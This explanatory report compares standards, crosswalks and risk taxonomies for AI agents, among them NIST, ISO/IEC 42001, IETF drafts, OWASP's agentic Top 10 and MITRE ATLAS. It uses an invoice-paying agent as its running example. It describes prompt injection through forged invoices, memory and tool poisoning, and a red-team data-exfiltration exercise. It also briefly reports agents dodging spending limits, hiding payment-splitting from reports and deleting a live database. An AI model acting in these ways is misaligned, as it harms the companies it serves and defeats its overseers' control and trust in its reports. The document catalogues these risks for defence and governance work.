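# Voluntary standards and crosswalks as a shared vocabulary for the risks of AI agents

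## What are voluntary standards and crosswalks, and why do they matter for AI agents?

A voluntary standard is a published, agreed document that no law requires anyone to follow. Standards bodies, government agencies and groups of practitioners have written many about the risks of artificial intelligence. Since 2025, a good number have covered AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, often over many steps and with little supervision. The writers often work separately and use different words for the same risk. A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one such document to related entries in another, and each link is called a mapping. A company that has organised its safeguards around one document can use a crosswalk to find where another covers the same risks.

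### What sets an AI agent apart from a chatbot

A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an AI agent can take actions itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) define agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions autonomously "in service of a specified goal". Such a system typically has at least one generative model and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools to act with. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. This is a working definition, not a legal one. *Mind The Gap* (2026) notes that Britain's data protection regulator acknowledges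 that agentic AI has no formal legal definition.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the month's overdue invoices. The agent searches a mailbox, opens the attachments, checks its notes on suppliers from earlier months and calls a payment tool. Unlike a chatbot, it can move money, and many steps separate the payment from the employee's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how planning steps, retrieved documents, the outputs of other tools and arguments that the model wrote come between the two. The employee never named a bank account, and the agent took it from an attachment. If a fraudster wrote that attachment and hid instructions in it, the agent may follow them, an attack called prompt injection.

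How much harm an AI agent can do depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, names five shifts that raise the risk: from tools that perceive to tools that act, from constrained to open environments, from low to high stakes, from small-scale to wide-ranging use, and from tools that people wrote to tools that AI wrote. The study treats economy-wide dangers, such as many financial agents withdrawing money at once, as mostly theoretical so far.

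When an agent has memory, an error can cause harm months later. A false supplier record that the agent saves in March can misdirect a payment in June, long after anyone has looked at the conversation it came from. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) argues that when an agent has both tools and memory, the security target changes "from content filtering to governed action". A filter that catches offensive or confidential text won't stop a transfer to the wrong account if the wording is unobjectionable.

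Agents also raise the question of whose authority they use. Companies built their systems of passwords, permissions and logs for human staff, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that these do not fully account for the speed, scale and behaviour of agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) favours reusing existing rules as a practical answer, so that an employee's assistant inherits that employee's access to documents. But the employee can probably open far more than the overdue invoices the assistant needs, and existing standards offer only limited ways to grant narrower access. Limiting authority is harder when several agents work together. The agent that reads the mail may have no right to pay anyone, yet hand the job to a sub-agent that does. Unless explicit rules govern what passes from one agent to the next, delegation can widen authority without anyone having decided to.

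Documents about ordinary software, or about AI before agents, mostly lack names for these problems. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. It lists problems such as unrepresentative or stale training data, drift, opacity and the difficulty of testing. None of its entries concerns an agent's tools or permissions, so a team working through the appendix would not find the forged invoice problem there. NIST wrote the framework to suit any AI technology, and it mentions in passing that risks can arise from a system's interactions with other AI systems, so the gap is in naming more than in scope.

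### The kinds of document

The AI RMF is a framework, meaning a structured set of outcomes or activities for managing risk, usually without pass-or-fail requirements. NIST arranged it under four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and accountability of the whole organisation, and runs through the other three. In Map, the organisation establishes what a system is for, who will use it, which outside components it contains and whom it could affect, which should be enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead. In Measure, it tests and tracks the risks it identified in Map. In Manage, it prioritises those risks, acts on them and continues to watch them.

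Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, which describe outcomes but leave the method open. For instance, one subcategory of Govern is that mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems. For a company with two hundred agents, that could mean a continuously updated register that names an owner for each agent, or a spreadsheet updated once a year. NIST says the actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may select only some of the categories. Two companies can therefore both truthfully report that they use the AI RMF even though they have done quite different things.

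A management-system standard is stricter because it sets requirements for how an organisation runs some part of its affairs. The one for AI is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001 after ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, which published it. Its requirements include leadership, planning, risk assessment, internal audit and corrective action. An organisation can hire an accredited body to certify that it meets them. Certification is voluntary, but an organisation that seeks it must meet the requirements. According to Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a certificate usually lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year. The auditor certifies the organisation's processes, so a buyer can learn something from a certificate about how a vendor manages AI, but very little about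 whether a particular agent would accept a forged invoice.

ISO/IEC 42001 also contains a control catalogue. A control is a safeguard or practice that should reduce a risk, and an annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives. A risk taxonomy instead sorts dangers into named categories. In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, together with ways to mitigate them. The draft indexes agent attacks so that other writers can cite a single entry, and its stated aim is "establishing a common language". Comments are open until 18 December 2026.

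A profile or overlay adapts a general document to a particular use. NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 keeps the four functions of the AI RMF and, according to Dhiman, adds twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, with more than two hundred suggested actions. Community guidance is advice that an open group of practitioners writes and maintains. OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, produces a lot of it. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, from November 2026, is a guide for people who build and defend individual agents or groups of agents.

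Crosswalks link all of these, and both official bodies and volunteers make them. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* is a public list of tables that link the AI RMF to other texts, including Singapore's testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business. NIST warns that inclusion in the list is not an endorsement and that neither document in a pair necessarily covers everything in the other. OWASP's volunteer-made *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

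NIST published the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, and the first two crosswalks on its list carry the same date. Documents specific to AI agents spread from 2025. In February 2026 NIST opened a programme for agents alone, which its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides into industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. By August 2026 a practitioner, Trent (2026), was cross-referencing OWASP's list of agent risks with guidance that the Five Eyes governments had issued in May, in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

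### Three jobs that depend on shared terms

A buyer choosing between two vendors of accounting agents may find that one vendor's test report has a line for "privacy leakage" and the other's has a line for "sensitive information disclosure". The buyer cannot tell from the labels whether the two tested the same thing. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies. These differ in more than wording. China's, for instance, sorts risks by their source rather than by the area of harm. They argue that, as a result, regulators cannot readily compare audits from different providers, and clients cannot judge what coverage they are getting. All three work for an auditing company that offers its own taxonomy as the solution, so they have an interest in describing the problem this way, but the buyer's difficulty is real.

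Their worked example also shows why a buyer needs to know the mechanism and test conditions as well as the name of a risk. They link one risk, the leakage of personal information, to entries in seven other frameworks, and grade some of the links as exact matches and others as close or narrow. They then use published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. Without prompting towards disclosure, the model revealed email addresses from its context in 0% of trials. This rose to 51% after one example of a model disclosing such data, and to 84% after three. Two vendors could therefore report 0% and 84% for the same risk in the same model. The same percentage can also mean different things, depending on the mechanism. In this scheme, the worst severity grade starts at 60% when a model repeats personal data that a user supplied, but at 30% when it reproduces such data from its training, because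 the user doesn't know that the training data contains it.

The second job is reading another company's incident report. "Our agent made an unauthorised payment" could describe an agent that got round its spending limit to finish a task, or one that obeyed instructions in a forged invoice. A reader who wants to avoid the same trouble should look at containment and monitoring in the first case and at untrusted documents in the second. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent that obeys an attacker's injected text counts as instructed, so the forged invoice case is not a control incident. The AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, and one event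 can be both. A "near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. A company without a term for such occurrences may never record them.

These terms are new and not yet settled, even within one agency. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, uses the broader term "SI incidents", which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A company that counts incidents in this broad sense will report far more of them than one that counts only control incidents, even if its agents are no worse. How to score severity is also unsettled. The three agencies advise organisations to set up severity scoring, but they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work.

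Auditors have the most to gain from shared terms, because the terms save them time. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a structure common to management-system standards, with identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions. An auditor who has already examined a company's internal audits for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, will find the matching requirement in 42001 under the same clause number, 9.2. Codes can also link documents of different kinds. When NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to limit an agent's access to what its task needs, they label the advice PR.AA-05, the code for the corresponding entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A security team that already collects evidence under that code knows where to find the evidence relevant to this advice.

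Evidence can be filed under the right code and still show nothing about agents, as when a review of access rights covers every employee but no agents. Dhiman sees large savings in using a single set of controls and evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the European Union's AI Act, since many companies now keep separate inventories and risk registers for each. But Dhiman also considers common crosswalks incomplete and in places misleading, because their tables imply that a law, a voluntary framework and a certifiable standard are interchangeable. A certificate for a company's management system, for example, does not establish that a given product meets the law. Dhiman's own scheme for combining the three is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it in long-term field studies.

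### Whether the words do any work

The value of voluntary standards and crosswalks depends on whether people who use the same term mean the same thing by it, and whether using it changes what anyone does.

The US government has recently provided a test case for the first. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is why recent NIST documents use the term "SI agents". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new term covers the same systems as the old one, including the invoice agent. But AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*,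 reports that some agencies still write "AI". NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) now has the new term as its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

A reader who took "SI agents" in the developers' sense would conclude that the three agencies' advice doesn't apply to the agents a company runs today. Crosswalks help more when two terms share one meaning than when one term has two meanings, as here, because identical labels seem to need no explanation.

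A company can adopt every term in a taxonomy without changing its agent's payment limit. When NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), it listed expected benefits for users, including clearer documentation and better sharing of information about risks. It encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved their risk management. NIST left its own evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work, including how to measure any improvement in the trustworthiness of AI systems.

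## How does informative text differ from a normative specification?

Normative text states what someone must do to conform to a document, while informative text explains or helps without adding requirements. "The agent shall pay only bank accounts that an employee has approved" is normative. "Fraudsters often send invoices with altered bank details" is informative because it doesn't require a company to change anything. Most documents contain both, so the labels fit passages better than whole documents. A specification consists largely of normative text that is precise enough to check a product or practice against.

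People often confuse three separate questions about a text: whether it states requirements, whether a law compels anyone to use it, and whether an auditor can attest that a company has met it. ISO/IEC 42001 is full of requirements, yet a company that ignores it breaks no law. The same is true of the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body behind many of the internet's core protocols. *The IETF is not the ‘standards police’* (2021), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes the temptation to search IETF documents for proof that someone else's system is "wrong", as though the IETF enforced what it publishes.

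| Document | Does it state requirements? | Does a law compel its use? | Can an auditor attest to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | No. It describes outcomes, and users select among them | No | No certification exists |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, alongside explanatory parts | No | Yes. Accredited bodies certify the organisation's management system |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for the companies and systems it covers | In part. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which many providers may do themselves |
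| Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting AI applications to tools | Yes, alongside recommendations | No | Software tests can check a product against the protocol, but a pass does not show that the agent is safe |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | No. It describes risks and suggests safeguards | No | No, though a tester can report having looked for each risk |
| A crosswalk | No | No | No, though a reviewer can check whether its links are accurate |

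The AI Act is the only binding text in the table, and its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Dhiman explains that the Act defines these mainly by lists of uses, including employment, creditworthiness and migration. Paying supplier invoices is not on those lists. Amendments agreed in May 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The company with the invoice agent may therefore have more obligations under a voluntary standard it has promised a customer to follow than under the Act. Contracts and statutes can give a voluntary text legal force without changing its wording.

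Certification needs specific criteria as well as the word "shall", because two auditors who read "the agent's log shall be adequate" could reach opposite verdicts on the same log. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) gives separate guidance on this problem to people who draft normative documents for use in assessments. Certification also needs someone to offer the certificate. NIST does not offer one for the AI RMF, so a vendor who advertises an "AI RMF certified" agent is relying on a scheme that NIST did not create.

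### Requirement words and annexes

ISO and IEC share a set of drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which ties each kind of statement to a verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or capability. "May" and "can" are often interchangeable in ordinary English, but in a standard the choice changes the meaning. "The agent may delete its own log" grants permission, while "The agent can delete its own log" means only that the agent is able to. ISO's drafters avoid "must" for their own requirements and keep it for obligations that come from outside the document, such as a law.

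If a committee writes "should" when it means "shall", no supplier has to comply with that provision. KANBrief (2015), a German periodical on standards and safety at work, warns that careless verb choice creates unintended room for interpretation and leaves users of the standard uncertain.

ISO and IEC also label each annex to a standard as normative or informative. A normative annex is as much a part of the standard as the main text, while an informative annex only helps the reader. In ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A is normative and lists 38 controls. Annex C catalogues sources of AI risk, such as model drift and lack of explainability. It is informative, so an auditor can't fail a company for leaving one of those sources out of its risk register.

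A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It has to compare its safeguards with the list and record, in a statement of applicability, which controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The auditor checks the reasons as well as the controls. A buyer can't tell from the certificate alone which controls the vendor applies, so it is worth asking for the statement too.

The IETF has its own vocabulary. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, gave it three main levels:

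- MUST, or SHALL, marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but that the implementer has to understand and weigh the consequences first.
- MAY marks an item as truly optional. A product that includes the option still has to work with one that omits it, and the other way round.

An IETF "SHOULD" is stronger than the everyday word, because a developer who skips it has followed the document only if they thought it through and had a good reason. Bradner also told writers to use these words sparingly, where they are needed for products to work together or to limit harmful behaviour, and not to impose a favourite method on implementers.

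Bradner had written that the key words are "often capitalized", which left readers unsure what a lower-case "must" meant. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) settled this by limiting the special meanings to words in capitals. In lower case, the words have their ordinary English meanings. The keyword guidelines from OASIS, another standards consortium, discuss a passage in which a lower-case "must" only describes an intended effect, while two upper-case ones are requirements for conformance. But a reader can't find every requirement by searching for capitals because, as Leiba points out, a lot of normative text uses none of the key words.

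### What an IETF status tells a reader

The force of a MUST also depends on the status of the document that contains it. The IETF publishes its finished documents in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), and many RFCs are not standards. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) sets out the statuses. It is a draft revision of the IETF's rules and was still in a working group's last call in July, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*.

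A specification enters the standards track as a Proposed Standard. By then it is stable, many people have reviewed it and it has no known technical omissions, but implementation is not usually required yet. It can become an Internet Standard after significant implementation and successful use. A Best Current Practice goes through much the same approval, but it records the community's view of how best to do something. Bradner's and Leiba's rules on key words are both Best Current Practices.

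Three other labels are outside the standards track. Experimental documents typically come out of research, Informational ones provide general information, and Historic ones are obsolete. Salz and Bradner write that documents with these labels "are not Internet Standards in any sense". An Informational RFC on agent security would not be a standard even if it used the word MUST throughout.

An Internet-Draft ranks below all of these. It is a working document with no formal status, and it expires after six months unless someone replaces it. IETF's *Internet-Drafts* states that anyone can write one and that the opinions in it are the authors' alone. Kumari (2025), a Google engineer, makes the point with a joke draft, *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all*, which claims that the Egyptians built the pyramids to sharpen razors and includes a section of miaows for cats.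 It also has the standard paragraph on key words, a requirement with a capitalised MUST, and a header that reads "Intended status: Standards Track". Kumari has kept the draft active since 2014 with more than twenty revisions, and notes that its age adds nothing to its authority.

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) also has "Standards Track" in its header. It proposes a format for records that would let an operator prove to a regulator what an agent did. The draft is detailed and contains many MUSTs, but "Standards Track" is the status its author hopes it will reach. The file name is a better guide to its current status. Farrel explains in advice to IETF working groups that a draft a group has formally adopted has "ietf" as the second part of its name, followed by the group's name. Sato's is named "draft-sato-soos-gar-05", so it is one person's submission.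 Even a working group's draft, such as the one by Salz and Bradner, remains a draft until the IETF approves it.

People filed more than thirty individual drafts on AI agents with the IETF in 2025 and 2026, some for commercial reasons. The makers of Pilot Protocol, a networking system for agents, concede on their blog that submitting drafts did not make it an IETF standard. They still list credibility among the benefits, because "We submitted an IETF Internet-Draft" makes a better impression than "we built a thing". A buyer can check such a claim by asking for the draft's file name and status.

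### Two meanings of "informative reference"

An IETF document divides its references into two lists. Normative references are documents a reader needs to understand or implement the text. Informative references are background reading, and an implementer can skip them.

The distinction matters in practice because a standards-track document normally may not depend on one of lower maturity. It may mention an unfinished draft as work in progress if it is complete and understandable without that draft. Sato's draft takes key definitions from companion drafts by the same author, and readers need to know nine of them first, so it could hardly become a standard on its own.

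NIST uses "informative reference" to mean a mapping of the kind found in crosswalks. For example, one reference links PR.AA-05, the access entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, to the least-privilege control in its catalogue of security controls. NIST has a formal method for recording these links. They may be the most useful part of the page for a security team, because they lead from a broad outcome to a specific safeguard. An engineer who reads the term in the IETF's sense may mistake the links for further reading and skip them.

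In both uses, the reference creates no duty, so a link from PR.AA-05 to a control does not require anyone to adopt the control.

### One idea in four forms

Suppose the company wants a record of every tool call its invoice agent makes, so that it can find out why a payment went to the wrong account. A drafter could word this in four ways.

| Form | Wording | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
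| Requirement | "The operator shall record the time, tool name, arguments and result of every tool call, and shall keep each record for 12 months." | Whether the log has an entry for each call, with all four fields, going back 12 months. A missing entry is a failure |
| Recommendation | "The operator should record every tool call." | Whether the operator keeps such a log and, if not, what its reason is. A missing log is not in itself a failure |
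| Explanatory note | "NOTE: Records of tool calls help investigators find the document that led to a payment." | Nothing about the operator. A reviewer could ask only whether the statement is true |
| Crosswalk row | "Company control LOG-1 (record every tool call) partly supports AI RMF Measure 2.4 (monitor the system's behaviour in production)." | Whether both entries exist, whether the row describes them correctly and whether "partly supports" is fair. The log itself could be empty |

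The auditor can check whether the operator met the requirement without trusting the log, because the bank has its own list of the payments the agent made. If the list shows 412 payments in June and the log shows 409 successful calls to the payment tool, the operator has failed, and the auditor knows which three payments to ask about.

Real documents differ in how strongly they call for logging. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol says that client software SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, so a product that keeps no log can still conform if its makers had a good reason. A control in ISO/IEC 42001 says the organisation "shall" decide at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, with use as the minimum. An auditor can check that decision and confirm that logging is on, but the company decides whether the log has to include the bank account number.

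Sato's draft shows how much more a tight requirement has to specify. Under the draft, the component that supervises the agent MUST produce a signed record at the end of every session, whether the session finished normally, timed out or crashed. It MUST NOT confirm the end of the session until it has stored the record. A tester can therefore stop the agent halfway through a payment run and see whether the record appears.

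The draft also addresses tampering. Each entry carries a hash, which is a short code computed from six fields, including the previous entry's hash. If someone alters one of the six fields, the codes no longer match. Sato warns that this chain does not cover an entry's full content. An auditor who checked only the chain could miss a change to any other field. Sato adds a second mechanism for the complete records.

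### Informative text or requirements?

People who favour informative documents for agent risks argue mainly that they can be published quickly and stay suited to changing technology. NIST left methods open in the AI RMF to keep the framework usable as technology changed. The IETF keeps its Informational status partly so that useful material can be published promptly. Salz and Bradner acknowledge that testing and open comment take time, while fast-moving technology needs standards soon. Binding text is even slower to change. The European Commission proposed the latest amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and negotiators did not agree on them until 7 May 2026, though much of the package only moved deadlines.

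Informative documents also let people keep their own terms. A vendor whose test reports use the term "privacy leakage" can link it to "sensitive information disclosure" in someone else's list without changing its software, contracts or old reports. A standard that required the second term would force the vendor to change it in all of them, and perhaps to do so again when the next edition came out.

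Those who want requirements argue that a document without them leaves nothing to test. Sato argues that without a standard format an agent's governance record is just a log file, "deletable, editable, and legally worthless". Sato is an advocate, though, and courts do accept ordinary business records. A stronger argument is that vendors can report very different leakage rates for the same model when nothing requires them to test under the same conditions, and better definitions would not help a buyer compare those rates.

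Precise wording also makes mistakes easier to find. At an IETF hackathon, other people checked Sato's method for protecting session records and found three ambiguities in it. Sato's next version resolved them, and the version after that replaced the method because the old one allowed a known kind of tampering. Nobody could have found such flaws in a sentence that only encouraged operators to keep good logs.

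The same episode weakens the argument from speed. Sato could revise the requirements quickly because the draft had no status and needed nobody's approval, so most of the delay in revising a document comes from the approval process rather than from the word "shall". OWASP's volunteers could write testable requirements tomorrow and correct them next month, though each correction would still oblige everyone who had built to the old text to change their systems.

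Requirements can also entrench the wrong practice. A company could record every tool call and pass its audit without ever reading the log, which after a year would hold suppliers' bank details that a thief could copy. The case for a requirement depends largely on whether anyone yet knows what good practice looks like. For tool-call logs, people know enough to write a test, because an auditor can compare the log with the bank's list. Names for agent risks are less settled, and a link between two lists of them is easier to correct than a compulsory term.

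## What names do the main documents give to agent risks?

Names for agent risks differ partly because the documents classify different things, so one event could correctly have a different name in each. OWASP's list covers weaknesses in applications that use agents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues the moves attackers make. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, splits an agent system into layers and looks for threats in each. Two profiles of NIST's AI RMF classify the work of managing risk, and a laboratory in Shanghai classifies what happened in a single agent run.

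### What counts as an AI agent

The documents don't all mean the same thing by "AI agent" either. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terms, applies the term to any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This old idea from computer science covers robot vacuum cleaners as well as language models with tools. NIST, NSA and CISA start from AI systems that act autonomously. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes agents more loosely and adds that human oversight is reduced.

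| Source | What makes something an agent | Robot vacuum cleaner | Chatbot without tools | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | It is automated, senses and responds to its environment, and acts to achieve its goals | Yes | Doubtful. It responds, but only with text | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | It is an AI system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously for a specified goal | Only if its software counts as AI. A generative model is typical but not essential | No, on the ordinary meaning of "action" | Yes |
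| Cunningham and Dotter | It decides, acts and interacts across environments with less human oversight | Doubtful. It works in one environment | No | Yes |

All three cover the invoice agent, so the differences matter little for most systems in this field. They matter more in borderline cases, such as when a clerk has to approve every payment the agent proposes. The three agencies' definition concerns what a system *can* do, and the same software could pay suppliers by itself if someone switched the approval step off. The company might still argue that, with the approval step on, the agent no longer acts autonomously and is outside the definition.

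The definitions also treat goals differently. ISO/IEC 22989 refers to the agent's own goals, while the agencies refer to a "specified" goal, which suggests that somebody set it. An agent that departs from its specified goal still counts as an agent under the agencies' definition, because otherwise they could not define incidents in which agents do things nobody asked for.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a database of attacks on AI, tags each attack technique with the kinds of system it applies to, including "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI". Hiding instructions in a document that a model will read has both tags, because it works against chatbots too. Getting a system to call its tools has only the agentic tag. Despite its name, "AI Agent Context Poisoning" has both tags, because an attacker can also plant false memories in a chatbot that keeps notes between conversations.

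### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work by over a hundred contributors. Michael Bargury of Zenity, one of the security executives OWASP quoted, said the list creates "a shared language of the major risks". The entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10, and the examples below apply each one to the invoice agent.

| Entry | Plain meaning | Example |
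|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay a different account |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | The agent pays one invoice forty times |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights that go beyond its task | The agent pays with the finance director's login, which it found in an old email |
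| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component the agent loads from outside is malicious or unsafe | A currency converter secretly copies every invoice to its maker |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Text the agent reads or writes ends up running as code | The agent runs a script from an attachment on the company's server |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False or malicious material enters what the agent remembers or reads, and changes what it does later | False bank details from March misdirect a payment in June |
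| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents don't check who sent a message or whether someone altered it | A forged message from the "approval agent" releases a payment |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows | A wrong exchange rate passes from the invoice agent to the budgeting and ordering agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems trustworthy | A clerk approves a fraudulent payment after reading the agent's confident summary |
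| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully, perhaps covertly | The agent splits payments to stay under its limit and leaves this out of its reports |

At the launch, even OWASP used two names for what is evidently the same entry. Its press release used "Agent Behavior Hijacking", while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, used "Agent Goal Hijack". The two phrases could mean different things. If a fraudster alters the bank details on an invoice, the agent's behaviour changes, but its goal is still to pay the month's suppliers. Anyone who cites the list should give the entry's code as well as its name.

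Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten "are not theoretical risks", and they name a real case for six of them. For ASI01, they name EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), it let an outsider extract data with a single crafted email. They describe the other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09) without naming a case, so their post supports the claim less well for those.

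ASI10 (rogue agents) has the least certain boundary. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate it with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database, the only one of their six cases without an outside attack. Auth0, a company that sells login software, summarises rogue agents as "compromised agents", which would leave the Replit case out. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes them as "compromised or malicious", and Snyk's *Rogue agents* uses the same two words in reverse order.

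PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* offers a way to reconcile these by treating the entry as a description of how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge, whatever the cause. Either an attack under ASI01 or a fault in the model could then lead to a rogue agent under ASI10. This reading fits OWASP's own example best, but it means that the term "rogue" doesn't identify the cause.

### Attacker techniques in ATLAS

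The two main levels of ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) are tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Exfiltration (data theft). Each technique has a code and a maturity label, from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized".

A single OWASP entry can correspond to a long chain of ATLAS techniques. Researchers at Zenity built a customer service agent that monitored an email inbox, modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey, and used prompt injection to make it leak data. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* reproduces the ATLAS record of this exercise, which lists 14 steps and 12 techniques. Two OWASP entries, ASI01 and ASI02, would probably cover all of it. Those two codes are enough for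 a developer deciding which weaknesses to fix first, but an investigator who wants to know at which step a defence could have stopped the attack needs the longer record.

MITRE also distinguishes between cases that look similar. In tool poisoning, someone tampers with the tool itself, so the term does not cover a mail tool that no one has tampered with delivering a malicious message. MITRE gives the example of a poisoned email tool that sends the user's message but secretly blind-copies the attacker. This works even if the model never reads or follows a malicious instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious text in incoming mail would miss it. A prompt injection could have the same result, a confidential message in the wrong inbox.

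ATLAS changes fast. Cunningham and Dotter report that one phase of work with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and MITRE now releases updates monthly. MITRE added tool poisoning in March 2026 and split it into three sub-techniques at the end of July, so an incident report from June would have a less specific label for this attack than one from August. Reports that use ATLAS codes therefore need to give the version.

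Every tactic in ATLAS is something an adversary does. This gives the catalogue a clear scope, but it means ATLAS has no code for an agent that causes harm without an attacker.

### System layers and management activities

MAESTRO, which the CSA published in February 2025, is a method for finding threats to agent systems. Its author, Ken Huang, divided such a system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models, the AI models at the core.
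2. Data operations, which covers the storage and retrieval of the data agents use.
3. Agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, the servers and networks it runs on.
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, business applications and other agents.

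Knowing a threat's layer helps a company see where to look and often which team has to act, but it doesn't identify the attack. "A threat in data operations" could be a forged invoice, a stolen database or an outdated supplier list. Reviewers may also disagree about the layer. Hidden text in an email arrives as data, but it works because the model treats part of that data as an instruction, and it causes harm because the framework lets the model send mail. MAESTRO allows for threats that cross layers, so a reviewer can list all three layers, but a count of threats by layer then depends heavily on how the reviewer tends to classify them.

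UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the CSA have each written a profile that adapts the AI RMF to agents. The main headings in a profile of this kind are the framework's own functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which name activities rather than risks. Prompt injection could therefore come up under several headings instead of having one definitive entry. A company would find out which untrusted documents its agent reads under Map, test whether the agent obeys instructions in them under Measure, and decide what to do about the result under Manage.

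### AgentDoG's three dimensions

OWASP uses more than one criterion to define its ten entries. ASI04 concerns where a problem comes from, ASI02 what the agent does, and ASI08 how far the damage spreads. If a malicious plug-in makes an agent misuse a payment tool and this affects several other agents, the incident fits all three entries.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) makes this objection to flat lists of agent risks in general. Its example is that people often list prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side, although the first is a source of risk and the second is not. The laboratory had a practical reason to care. It was training models to read the record of an agent's run and diagnose what went wrong, and overlapping labels make a diagnosis hard to score. It therefore asks three separate questions about each run:

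- **Risk source:** where did the risk come from? There are eight entries in four groups, which are the user's input, what the agent observes, external tools and the agent's own reasoning.
- **Failure mode:** how did it show in what the agent did? Six entries concern behaviour, such as improper tool use, and five concern harmful text.
- **Real-world harm:** what damage followed? The ten entries include financial, physical, privacy and reputational harm.

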